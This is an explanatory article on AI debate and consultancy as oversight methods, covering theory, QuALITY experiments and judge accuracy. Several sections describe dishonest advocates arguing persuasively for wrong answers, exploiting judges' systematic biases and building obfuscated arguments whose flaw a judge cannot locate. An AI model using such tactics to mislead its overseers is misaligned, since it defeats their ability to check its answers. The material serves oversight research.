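# How verdicts in AI debate and consultancy experiments depend on the protocol and the judges

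## How debate and consultancy experiments work

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their human supervisors. Two advocates, usually copies of the same language model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge picks one. Researchers mostly compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Since 2022, several groups have tested these methods on questions with known answers and measured how often the judge picked the right one. Accuracy has varied with which people or models judge, the order of speaking, what the judge may read, and the skill of the advocates.

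### The 2018 proposal

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People write examples for a model to imitate, or they rate its outputs and the training rewards what they rate highly. Both methods need a person who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked what to do when no such person is available. People can recognise some things they cannot produce, such as a robot's backflip, but an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for its reader to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but the reader may be unable to tell whether that criticism is sound without a further criticism of it. They proposed running this exchange as a game.

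In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. Training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because it should have learned to choose an answer it could defend. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and the complexity theorem they offered in support uses an algorithm as the judge.

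"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans back toward her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate should end when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty doesn't show when that is, because the judge could have felt certain after any of these statements. According to the paper, the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end, and asking for the judge's opinion during the debate is a way to check.

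In 2018 no AI system could argue in ordinary language well enough for a test. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the advocates information that the judge could not see, as a substitute for greater reasoning ability. In their small trial the judge was an image classifier that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Most later experiments have kept this information gap but used a short story instead of an image. The alternative is a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the advocates are more able than the judge.

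### One question, two sessions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about a story in which Eddie goes on a hike with his neighbour Teena. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. According to the answer key, she joins Eddie to prospect for uranium, they find nothing and they have lunch. According to the rival answer, she joins him on a hike where he teaches her about isotopes. Two language models with access to the story each argued for one answer. The human judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the models wrote.

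The isotope side had good evidence, a passage in which Eddie does explain how scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round, its opponent said that conversation took place at a dinner after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. The isotope side quoted more of Eddie's explanations and, in the last round, dismissed the point about timing. The judge chose the prospecting hike with 85% confidence.

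In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant who must defend the isotope answer can open with the same passage. If the judge asks when the conversation took place, the consultant can reply with another passage about uranium. Nobody in the session has a reason to quote the passage about the dinner, so the judge has to guess whether no contrary evidence exists or the consultant is holding it back. Khan and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily find convincing quotes for either answer to this question.

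The protocol consists of the many choices experimenters make before a debate or consultancy session starts. Among the main studies, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and collected their sessions between February and August 2023. Khan and colleagues ran their human trials from November 2023 to January 2024. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models in every role, all of them now several generations old.

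| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | People; GPT-4 | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | Mainly Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Judges | People | People and models | Models |
| Rounds | Until the judge stops | Three | Three by default |
| Turns in debate | Simultaneous openings, then sequential | Simultaneous | Simultaneous; sequential as a variant |
| Judge's questions in debate | Yes | In one variant | No |
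| Sides | Experimenter assigns | Experimenter assigns | Experimenter assigns; model's own choice in open variants |

In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees what the other is writing. In a sequential round, the second speaker can answer the first immediately, and in the last round nobody can answer the second speaker. A judge who controls the number of rounds can continue until they have no doubts left, but can also stop before hearing the better argument.

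Quotes are the only part of a transcript that the judge can rely on without trusting an advocate. Khan and colleagues had software compare each quote with the story and mark exact matches, and they told judges to trust only those. They note that without such a check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story that makes it true. Length limits stop advocates from pasting in the whole text. Michael and colleagues allowed a debater 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotes, and Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words. Both studies gave a lone consultant twice as much, so that the judge gets the same amount to read per round in a consultancy as in a debate.

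In the 2018 game, agents choose their answers and may choose the same one. Assigning sides instead guarantees that one debater defends the answer in the key and the other defends a wrong one. In open debate and open consultancy, an advocate argues for the answer it would choose.

Incentives belong to the protocol too. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour but ranked them by a score,

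$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gives to the answer in the key and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and stops at 85% on the right answer scores about −0.33. The same confidence in the wrong answer costs about −2.84, while a judge who declares 50% at the outset gets −1. Over many sessions the best policy is to report one's real confidence and to stop when another round seems unlikely to add much.

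### The QuALITY reading task

Most of the experiments with hidden stories use *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and write questions with four answer options. Two sets of annotators then tried every question. Five people per question had 45 seconds, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword. Another three or five read the whole text without a time limit, answered, said whether the question had a single best answer, and picked the wrong option that was the best distractor.

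Pang and colleagues set the answer key by majority vote, counting the writer's answer along with those of the untimed readers. They discarded questions that had no majority or that most readers thought ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong. When new readers with the full text answered a sample of the questions, their majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of questions overall and 89.1% of the hard ones.

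Michael and colleagues filtered the questions further, keeping hard ones that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Khan and colleagues also required that all untimed readers judge the question unambiguous and that the writer's own answer match the vote. Both groups cut the four options to two, the answer marked correct and the best distractor, and used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts.

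Fiction matters because general knowledge doesn't help judges answer questions about it. A judge who knows about uranium still can't work out what Eddie did on his hike. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Withholding the story therefore makes an ordinary reader a non-expert who can learn about it only through the advocates. The judge lacks only access, and could follow the story as well as anyone if allowed to read it. A person supervising a system with better reasoning may not follow the material as well as the system does, even with full access.

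### Judge accuracy and its baselines

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. In a debate between two copies of a model this is a plain count. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues run each question with the consultant on the right side and again with the consultant on the wrong side, and average:

$$\alpha_{\text{consultancy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\alpha_{\text{right}} + \alpha_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

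where $\alpha_{\text{right}}$ is the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the keyed answer and $\alpha_{\text{wrong}}$ the accuracy when it defends the other. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%, no better than a coin. The average also hides something. If a consultant becomes more convincing by the same amount on both sides, so that the two figures go from 80% and 70% to 90% and 60%, judge accuracy stays at 75%. It falls only when the consultant gains more from practice at defending wrong answers than at defending right ones.

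The other comparison is direct answering, in which the judge decides without an advocate. For tasks with a source text, Kenton and colleagues test the judge without the text, to set a lower baseline for accuracy, and with it, to show roughly how much full information improves accuracy.

The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, partly to give the judge the same even odds as in a debate. Michael and colleagues give another reason, based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training rewards whatever sounds true, and a model could learn to argue for falsehoods without anyone intending it. The consultancy experiment produces that behaviour on purpose, by telling the consultant to argue well for a wrong answer, to show how a judge would fare against such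 a model.

Making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time is deliberately harsh. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on ratings may be right far more often than that, and Kenton and colleagues think the even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that is evidence that an opponent helps them against a dishonest expert. Debate has to beat direct answering, where the judge hears no advocates, to provide evidence that judges should listen to advocates at all.

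### When the verdict sets the standard

All of these scores require an answer key, but developers want to use debate on questions that have none. Without a key, the judge's task changes. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. They observe that when a question is badly worded, the session becomes an argument about what the writer meant. Outside the experiment there is no such writer, so judges would have to settle ambiguities based on their own situation, values and reasons for asking, much as the best holiday depends on who is travelling.

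If developers trained a system on such questions, the training would reward whichever answer won the verdict, so the verdict would become the standard instead of an estimate to check against it. The target would then be debate-defined, meaning that the right answer is whatever a judge would conclude after a specified debate. Somebody has to specify the judge, the rounds, the evidence and the incentives. If all reasonable ways of doing so lead to the same answer, the definition gives one target. Otherwise it gives several, and the developer picks one by picking a protocol.

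When two sessions on the same question end in different verdicts, one of the judges got it wrong, but the error can be partly due to poor advocacy by the honest debater. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often several per debate. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round.

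Another reading is random noise. The same judge might decide differently on another day, and some verdicts are slips. In 4% of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the judge's written explanation favoured one answer but the judge clicked the other. Pooling votes reduces noise, though it would not correct an error that most judges share. In Khan and colleagues' human-judged debates, pooling up to about six judgements per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, although they leave open whether this cancelled the judges' lapses or the debaters'.

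The remaining explanation is that the procedure changes what the judge is trying to find, so neither judge has made a mistake. This is plausible even for filtered questions. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, how correct the keyed answer really was, and in 10% of the ratings the debaters called it fully arguable. On such a question, a judge who guesses what the writer intended and a judge who looks for the most defensible reading could consistently choose different answers.

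Repeating a session under the same rules exposes noise, but telling a shared error from a shifting target is harder because it takes a standard that does not come from a debate. Accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish the two. Two protocols that each reach 88% on two-answer questions may agree on every verdict or on as few as 76% of them, depending on whether they fail on the same questions, and two protocols that always agree may both be wrong. An answer key with one right answer per question also forces the scorer to count every stable disagreement as a mistake. Researchers also discard the questions that careful readers find ambiguous, so they run these experiments on the questions where a shifting target is least likely to show up.

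## What the theory of debate assumes about the judge

The formal argument for debate is a theorem by Irving and colleagues about a game. If both debaters play as well as possible, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE. A check is quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle when its memory is limited in the same way, however long it runs. The computation can take too many steps for anyone to check one by one. If a single advocate gives the same judge a written proof instead, the judge can settle the questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

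### From a million steps to one

Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰) ends in "yes", and Bob denies it. The judge can check any one step but doesn't have time to check them all, so Alice must state exactly what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. She is now claiming that the first half of the computation leads from the start to that state, and that the second half leads from that state to "yes". If her original claim is false, at least one of these two claims is false, whatever state she gives. Bob picks a half to dispute, and Alice must then state what the memory contains at its midpoint.

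After 20 exchanges, Alice and Bob are arguing about a single step, and the judge checks whether the rules of the computation allow it. If Alice's claim is true and she reports every midpoint correctly, the step passes. If her claim is false, Bob can pick a false half every time and reach a step that fails. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one exchange.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, because Alice has to know each midpoint and Bob has to know which half is false. The judge needs much less and makes only one small check. But that check has to be right, because nothing else in the debate can correct an error in it.

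The theorem describes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. When the debaters take turns and the judge's answers are fixed, one of them can always force a win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write the condition for a "yes" as

$$\forall \alpha_1\, \exists \beta_1 \dots \forall \alpha_k\, \exists \beta_k : V(x, \alpha, \beta) = 1,$$

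where $x$ is the question, the $\alpha$s are the moves of the debater arguing for "no", the $\beta$s are the replies of the debater arguing for "yes", and $V$ is the rule by which the judge decides. Whatever the "no" side does, the "yes" side has a reply that wins. They point out that $V$ completely determines which questions get a "yes".

The theory guarantees that one debater has a winning strategy only if the debaters take turns. If they write at the same time, as in most of the experiments with models, neither may have one. Their best strategy may be to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then the theory gives only a probability for each verdict.

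### A debate with four possible endings

A small example shows how the verdict depends on the judge. Alice argues that a particular flat is a good one to rent. Bob can raise one of two objections, and Alice can give one of two replies. The judge, who could be Carol or Dan, then decides whether the reply meets the objection.

| Bob's objection | Alice's reply | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The bedroom faces a courtyard | Accepts | Accepts |
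| Noise | Lorries can't use the road at night | Rejects | Rejects |
| Cost | The rent includes heating | Rejects | Rejects |
| Cost | You can walk to work | Accepts | Rejects |

To find the result under best play, work backwards from these endings, which are the leaves of the tree. Alice wins if each objection has at least one reply that the judge accepts. Writing 1 for "accepts" and 0 for "rejects", Carol's verdict is

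$$(1 \lor 0) \land (0 \lor 1) = 1,$$

so Alice wins. Dan doesn't think that saving a bus fare makes up for the high rent. For him the last leaf is 0, and

$$(1 \lor 0) \land (0 \lor 0) = 0.$$

Bob raises the cost, Alice has no good reply, and the verdict flips.

Some differences between judges don't change the verdict. If Carol also accepted the reply about lorries, Alice would still win. Two judges can therefore disagree about many leaves and reach the same verdict, although a disagreement about a single leaf is sometimes enough to reverse it. The theorem determines the result for a given judge, but it gives no reason to choose Carol over Dan.

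### Human answers as the definition of correct

There is a fact about who is right when the last step is arithmetic, but when it is a matter of human judgement, theorists usually represent the human as an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses this set-up, and its stated aim is to find protocols that solve broad classes of problems while rarely asking the human. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses of debate treat the human's answers as defining what is correct. In that framework neither Carol nor Dan can be mistaken about the flat, because they are different oracles and define different right answers.

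The most influential version is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023. It drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The task is a computation that a debater can run and that sometimes requires a human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole run, including the judgements she expects from the human, and the other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step and consults the human only if the step depends on a human judgement. The honest debater does little more work than running the computation requires, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

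Real people don't always give the same answer twice, so the 2023 work also covers an oracle that answers at random with some fixed probability of "yes" for each question. This requires the computation $M$ to be $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that for the human oracle $O$ and any other oracle $O'$,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| \le K \max_z \left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

If $K$ is 5 and two people's chances of saying "yes" never differ by more than 2 percentage points on any question, the chance that the whole computation returns "yes" differs by at most 10 points. So the condition predicts similar results from similar judges. When judges hold firm opposing views, as Carol and Dan do when they differ by 100 points on one leaf, the bound allows any difference in their results.

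Because Bob points to one step, the judge also has little to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) call the number of bits the judge has to read the debate query complexity. Suppose the computation is a circuit with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the gate's number and three for the values of the gate and its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

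This is a count of bits read by a fixed algorithm, so it doesn't show whether judges would differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions how the count changes when the protocol also asks for human value judgements, and whether debates between real language models need as few reads as the theory predicts. With so few reads, a judge who gets one wrong can easily reach the wrong verdict.

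### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A good final check helps only if the debaters can find the right claim to check. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe debates in which the dishonest side kept steering the discussion away from the weak parts of its argument. To stop this, they had the debaters pick one claim at a time to examine, until the judge had to decide only a very narrow claim. Ambiguity then became the problem, because it is hard to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, and a dishonest debater can exploit the vagueness. Two judges who read the final claim differently are answering different questions, so one should expect their verdicts to vary.

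They also identified the obfuscated arguments problem, which remains even if every claim is clear. Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into a thousand intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of her thousand claims is false. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but there is no known way to find its factors in a reasonable time, so he can't tell which claim to attack. If the rules make him choose one, he will almost certainly choose a true claim and lose.

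A perfect judge doesn't help Bob, and a hundred perfect judges who saw the same debate would all give the same wrong verdict. Agreement between judges is therefore no evidence that the argument is sound. Michael and colleagues note that if such arguments are easy to make and look like legitimate long arguments, debate might not converge on the truth.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol that doesn't force the honest side to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the primality example, the estimator can give every interval a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the prover doesn't know the factors, she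 can't point to an interval where that number is clearly wrong. But if there are a thousand such subclaims, we should expect about one to be false, so the argument doesn't establish that the number is prime.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, but only under stability assumptions. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the answer to the main claim. The argument from a thousand intervals is unstable, because moving each subclaim's probability from 99.9% to 100% changes the answer from composite to prime. Even an honest prover whose number really is prime couldn't win with this argument and would need a different one.

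One way to get stability is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, so that one bad piece doesn't change the result. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that this can fail when the evidence isn't independent. If five reports all repeat one mistaken source, their five votes provide no more evidence than one. The post's author doesn't work on debate protocols and had not had the argument checked by anyone who does. The post quotes the 2025 paper as conceding that nobody can verify independence by querying the oracles.

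Human judgement therefore needn't be exact, but the question must have an argument that holds despite small errors in that judgement. Judges who differ slightly should then reach the same verdict. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest that a system might need this stability to give useful answers, but not strictly to be safe. They are more worried that some false claims may have convincing step-by-step arguments. They say prover-estimator debate doesn't avoid this failure, but protocols in which a debater challenges one written-out step do.

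### Errors that a debater can aim for

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out during training. They worry more about systematic errors, such as those that arise when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions. They want a limit on the systematic error in human judgement, and another on how far a model that simulates the human judge differs from the human. They leave open how low these limits must be.

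A judge's systematic errors do much more damage than random ones because a debater can choose which statement to dispute. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 true statements and the judge is right about 99% of them. If the mistakes are random, Bob can't predict them and wins about one debate in a hundred. If the judge is always wrong about the same statement and Bob knows which it is, he disputes that one every time and wins every debate.

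In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they propose diverse juries as a possible remedy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). If three jurors each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if a bias gives each juror a 60% chance of being wrong on some question, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and adding jurors raises that figure. The proposal therefore relies on verdicts varying between judges, and it implies that a panel with a common bias will agree on the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues have since tested several kinds of panel.

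Irving and colleagues hoped to limit manipulation by keeping statements short. An attack on the judge's weaknesses would then take many statements, and the opponent could point out the attack. This defence works if the judge believes the warning, which is doubtful when the weakness is a bias the judge doesn't recognise.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep the truth separate from what the human says. In their model, one AI system defends a claim, as in consultancy, and a human runs a series of small checks that may go wrong. If someone supplies upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, Zhang and colleagues can cap the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the AI system does. More checks give more protection against false claims, but each is another chance for a true claim to fail. If a true claim has a 98%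 chance of surviving each check, its chance of surviving ten is about 82%.

Verdicts can vary in this model because people differ in expertise, effort and fatigue, and the model treats any such difference as a difference in error. The model covers only statements with a definite truth value, which may exclude the example of the flat. Some evidence also suggests that small checks are less uniform than would suit the theory. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

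### Judges too weak to settle the dispute

In the theory described so far, the judge has only a small task at the end, but in most experiments the judge reads two long arguments and has to weigh them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) model this situation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They define $q$ as the probability that the judge picks the right answer when two advocates still disagree, and assume that $q$ never falls as the judge becomes more capable. For a judge with no ability at the task, $q$ is one half. In a debate, neither advocate is allowed to concede, so judge accuracy is essentially $q$.

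Their alternative lets advocates change their minds. Two models that begin with different answers look for the crux, the particular premise or step they disagree about, and after each turn either may adopt the other's answer. They may end up agreeing on the right answer, agreeing on the wrong one, or still divided. Leaving out small error terms,

$$\text{judge accuracy} \approx P_{\text{agree, right}} + q\,P_{\text{divided}}.$$

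Suppose these outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. With collaboration, a judge who can only guess is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% in a debate, while a judge with $q = 0.9$ is right 77% of the time, compared with 90% in a debate. This is the idea behind their theorem that collaboration does at least as well as debate for every judge below some level of capability.

The theorem requires reasonably calibrated advocates. Jiang and colleagues define calibration by the average squared gap between an advocate's confidence in the right answer and whether it chooses that answer. By that measure, an advocate who is 99% sure of the wrong answer and chooses it also looks well calibrated. The conclusion holds only if advocates usually become confident in the right answer, which is a much stronger requirement. Jiang and colleagues also assume that advocates generally follow instructions,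 which excludes the dishonest models that debate was designed to handle, and they say that both methods are vulnerable to such models.

On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. The theory predicts that accuracy in debates will vary with the judge's ability, and will vary much less when advocates usually reach agreement. But the judges would then agree with one another largely because they accept whatever the advocates settled on, even when it is wrong.

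### Debaters who miss the winning move

An equilibrium result describes what debaters could achieve, while an experiment records what particular debaters did. In the flat example, Carol decides for Alice if both debaters play their best. But if Bob brings up the cost and Alice replies about heating, Carol decides for Bob. Her verdict then matches Dan's, although the two judges still disagree about the one leaf on which they differ. To play well, Alice has to know which reply Carol would accept, so a debater who has learned to persuade one judge may choose badly in front of another.

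A wrong verdict in an experiment doesn't refute the theorem, since the honest debater may have missed a winning argument. Michael and colleagues deliberately studied how people argue and judge before their strategies have converged. High accuracy doesn't confirm the theorem either, because two advocates might help the judge by each bringing up evidence the other would leave out, without narrowing the dispute to one checkable step.

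*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a follow-up to the 2018 digit experiment, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. When the judge was a fixed model, accuracy in consultancy fell as the advocate became more capable, while accuracy in debate held steady, as the theory would suggest. But debate barely beat pooling the same judge's guesses over random selections from the image, and with judges trained for the task it did about as well as consultancy. The post concludes that the opponent helped mostly by keeping the advocate from exploiting the judge's quirks, not through the mechanism in the complexity theorem. The result comes from one image task and may not carry over to arguments in words.

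The theory suggests a way to find out why verdicts differ. If judges disagree because debaters miss good arguments, the disagreement should shrink as debaters learn to argue well before each judge. If the judges would give different answers at the leaves of the debate tree, the disagreement should persist or grow as debaters improve, because each debater will steer towards the leaf where that judge's answer decides the debate.

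## Human debaters before human judges

In 2022 and 2023, skilled people still argued much better than language models, so a group at New York University hired people to play the experts. If judges could find the truth by listening to human debaters, they might later be able to do the same with capable AI systems. The group ran three studies on questions from QuALITY. In the two 2022 studies, reading arguments for both answers didn't help the judges. In the 2023 study, judges were right more often in debates than in consultancies.

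### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments covering 112 texts, and half of the arguments defend right answers.

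The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the whole story on screen and could click on a quote to see it in context. Judges rotated through three conditions, in which they saw only the story, the story and quotes from both sides, or the story, the quotes and the arguments. They never saw the same question twice.

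Judges were more accurate with the quotes, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best distractor. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotes, and 71.7% with the story, quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

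Many judges didn't trust the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 51 said they used them and 21 said they ignored them from the start or gave up on them later. The judges who used them were no more accurate. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length.

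Some judges were consistently better than others. Judges who were more accurate with the story alone also tended to be more accurate when they had the arguments too (r = 0.43), which suggests that the experiment partly measured skill at searching a text quickly. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither side pointed out what was wrong with the other's case.

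### Adding a rebuttal

To test that explanation, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired new writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had the story and up to five minutes for each judgement, and gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the quotes but no arguments.

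Judges could also abstain. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60% sure of an answer. A second scheme raised that threshold to 75%. The final verdicts, in per cent, were:

| Payment scheme | What the judge saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Quotes | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Abstain below 60% | Quotes and arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
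| Abstain below 75% | Quotes | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotes and arguments | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments made no significant difference under either payment scheme. Under the stricter scheme, judges who committed to an answer were right 83% of the time with or without arguments. The payment scheme mattered more than the arguments. Among judges who read arguments, the stricter scheme cut wrong verdicts from 20.7% to 13.3%, mostly because more of them abstained.

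Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. Members of the research team reread a sample of the arguments and rebuttals and gave both average scores above 7 out of 10. They found that 90% of the rebuttals on the correct side and 85% of those on the incorrect side clearly responded to the opposing argument.

The questions may have been part of the problem. On some, one answer was plainly false, and its defender had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be defensible even if one was better. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions make QuALITY especially difficult for debate.

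### Debates that last until the judge stops

Michael and colleagues changed most of this design. They recruited 19 people to act as both advocates and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Judges could see only the parts of the story that the advocates quoted. After each round, the judge wrote back with questions or complaints, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The debaters could see these probabilities and adapt to them.

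The group settled on these rules after trying debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided when to finish. Judges were left with basic confusions, and debaters repeated the same points. Debates also often ended too soon, because the honest debater overestimated how strong their case looked to a judge who hadn't read the story.

One published transcript shows how much the judge's questions can matter. The debaters disagreed about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in *The Cool War*, sells small arms to some Cubans. According to the answer key, he wants to use them as scapegoats. The rival answer is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the right answer only a 30% probability and asked its defender what an ambulance had to do with the plan. A round later, the judge was at 60% and asked how the Cubans had been framed.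 The debater replied that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate at 99%, noting that this evidence came later in the story than the other side's and that the other side hadn't contested it.

In a human consultancy on the same question, the judge reached the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues chose this question because debate succeeded on it where consultancy failed, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

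Under the group's scoring rule, which charges 0.05 for each extra round, the judge of the Pashkov debate did well by continuing twice and finishing at 99%:

$$S = \log_2(0.99) - 0.05 \times 2 \approx -0.11.$$

Stopping after the opening statements, with 30% on the right answer, would have scored log₂(0.30), or about −1.74.

A judge who is already fairly sure can still gain by continuing. Someone who is 90% confident, and right to be, can expect a score of

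$$0.9\log_2(0.9) + 0.1\log_2(0.1) \approx -0.47.$$

At 92% confidence, the expected score is about −0.40. A round that raises justified confidence by two points improves it by about 0.07, more than the 0.05 penalty for the round.

### Accuracy, effort and confidence

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions. In some of them GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, but people judged all of them.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
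|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Human debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of human consultancies, and revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to support every claim with a quote because the judge has no other reason to believe it, whereas a claim in a debate gains some credibility if the opponent can't refute it.

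Judges reached the right verdict in 130 of 154 human debates (84%) and 71 of 96 human consultancies (74%). This ten-point difference is fairly weak evidence that debate leads to more accurate verdicts. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 21 points. One more right verdict in a consultancy would have raised the p-value to about 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

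Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were also not perfectly controlled. They began collecting debates in February 2023, but developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and participants came and went during those months. By the time the group began regular meetings to review failed sessions, the participants had a lot of practice with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultants and GPT-4. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained after the researchers adjusted for which judges took part in which condition (p = 0.049). The adjustment doesn't account for differences between advocates or for practice.

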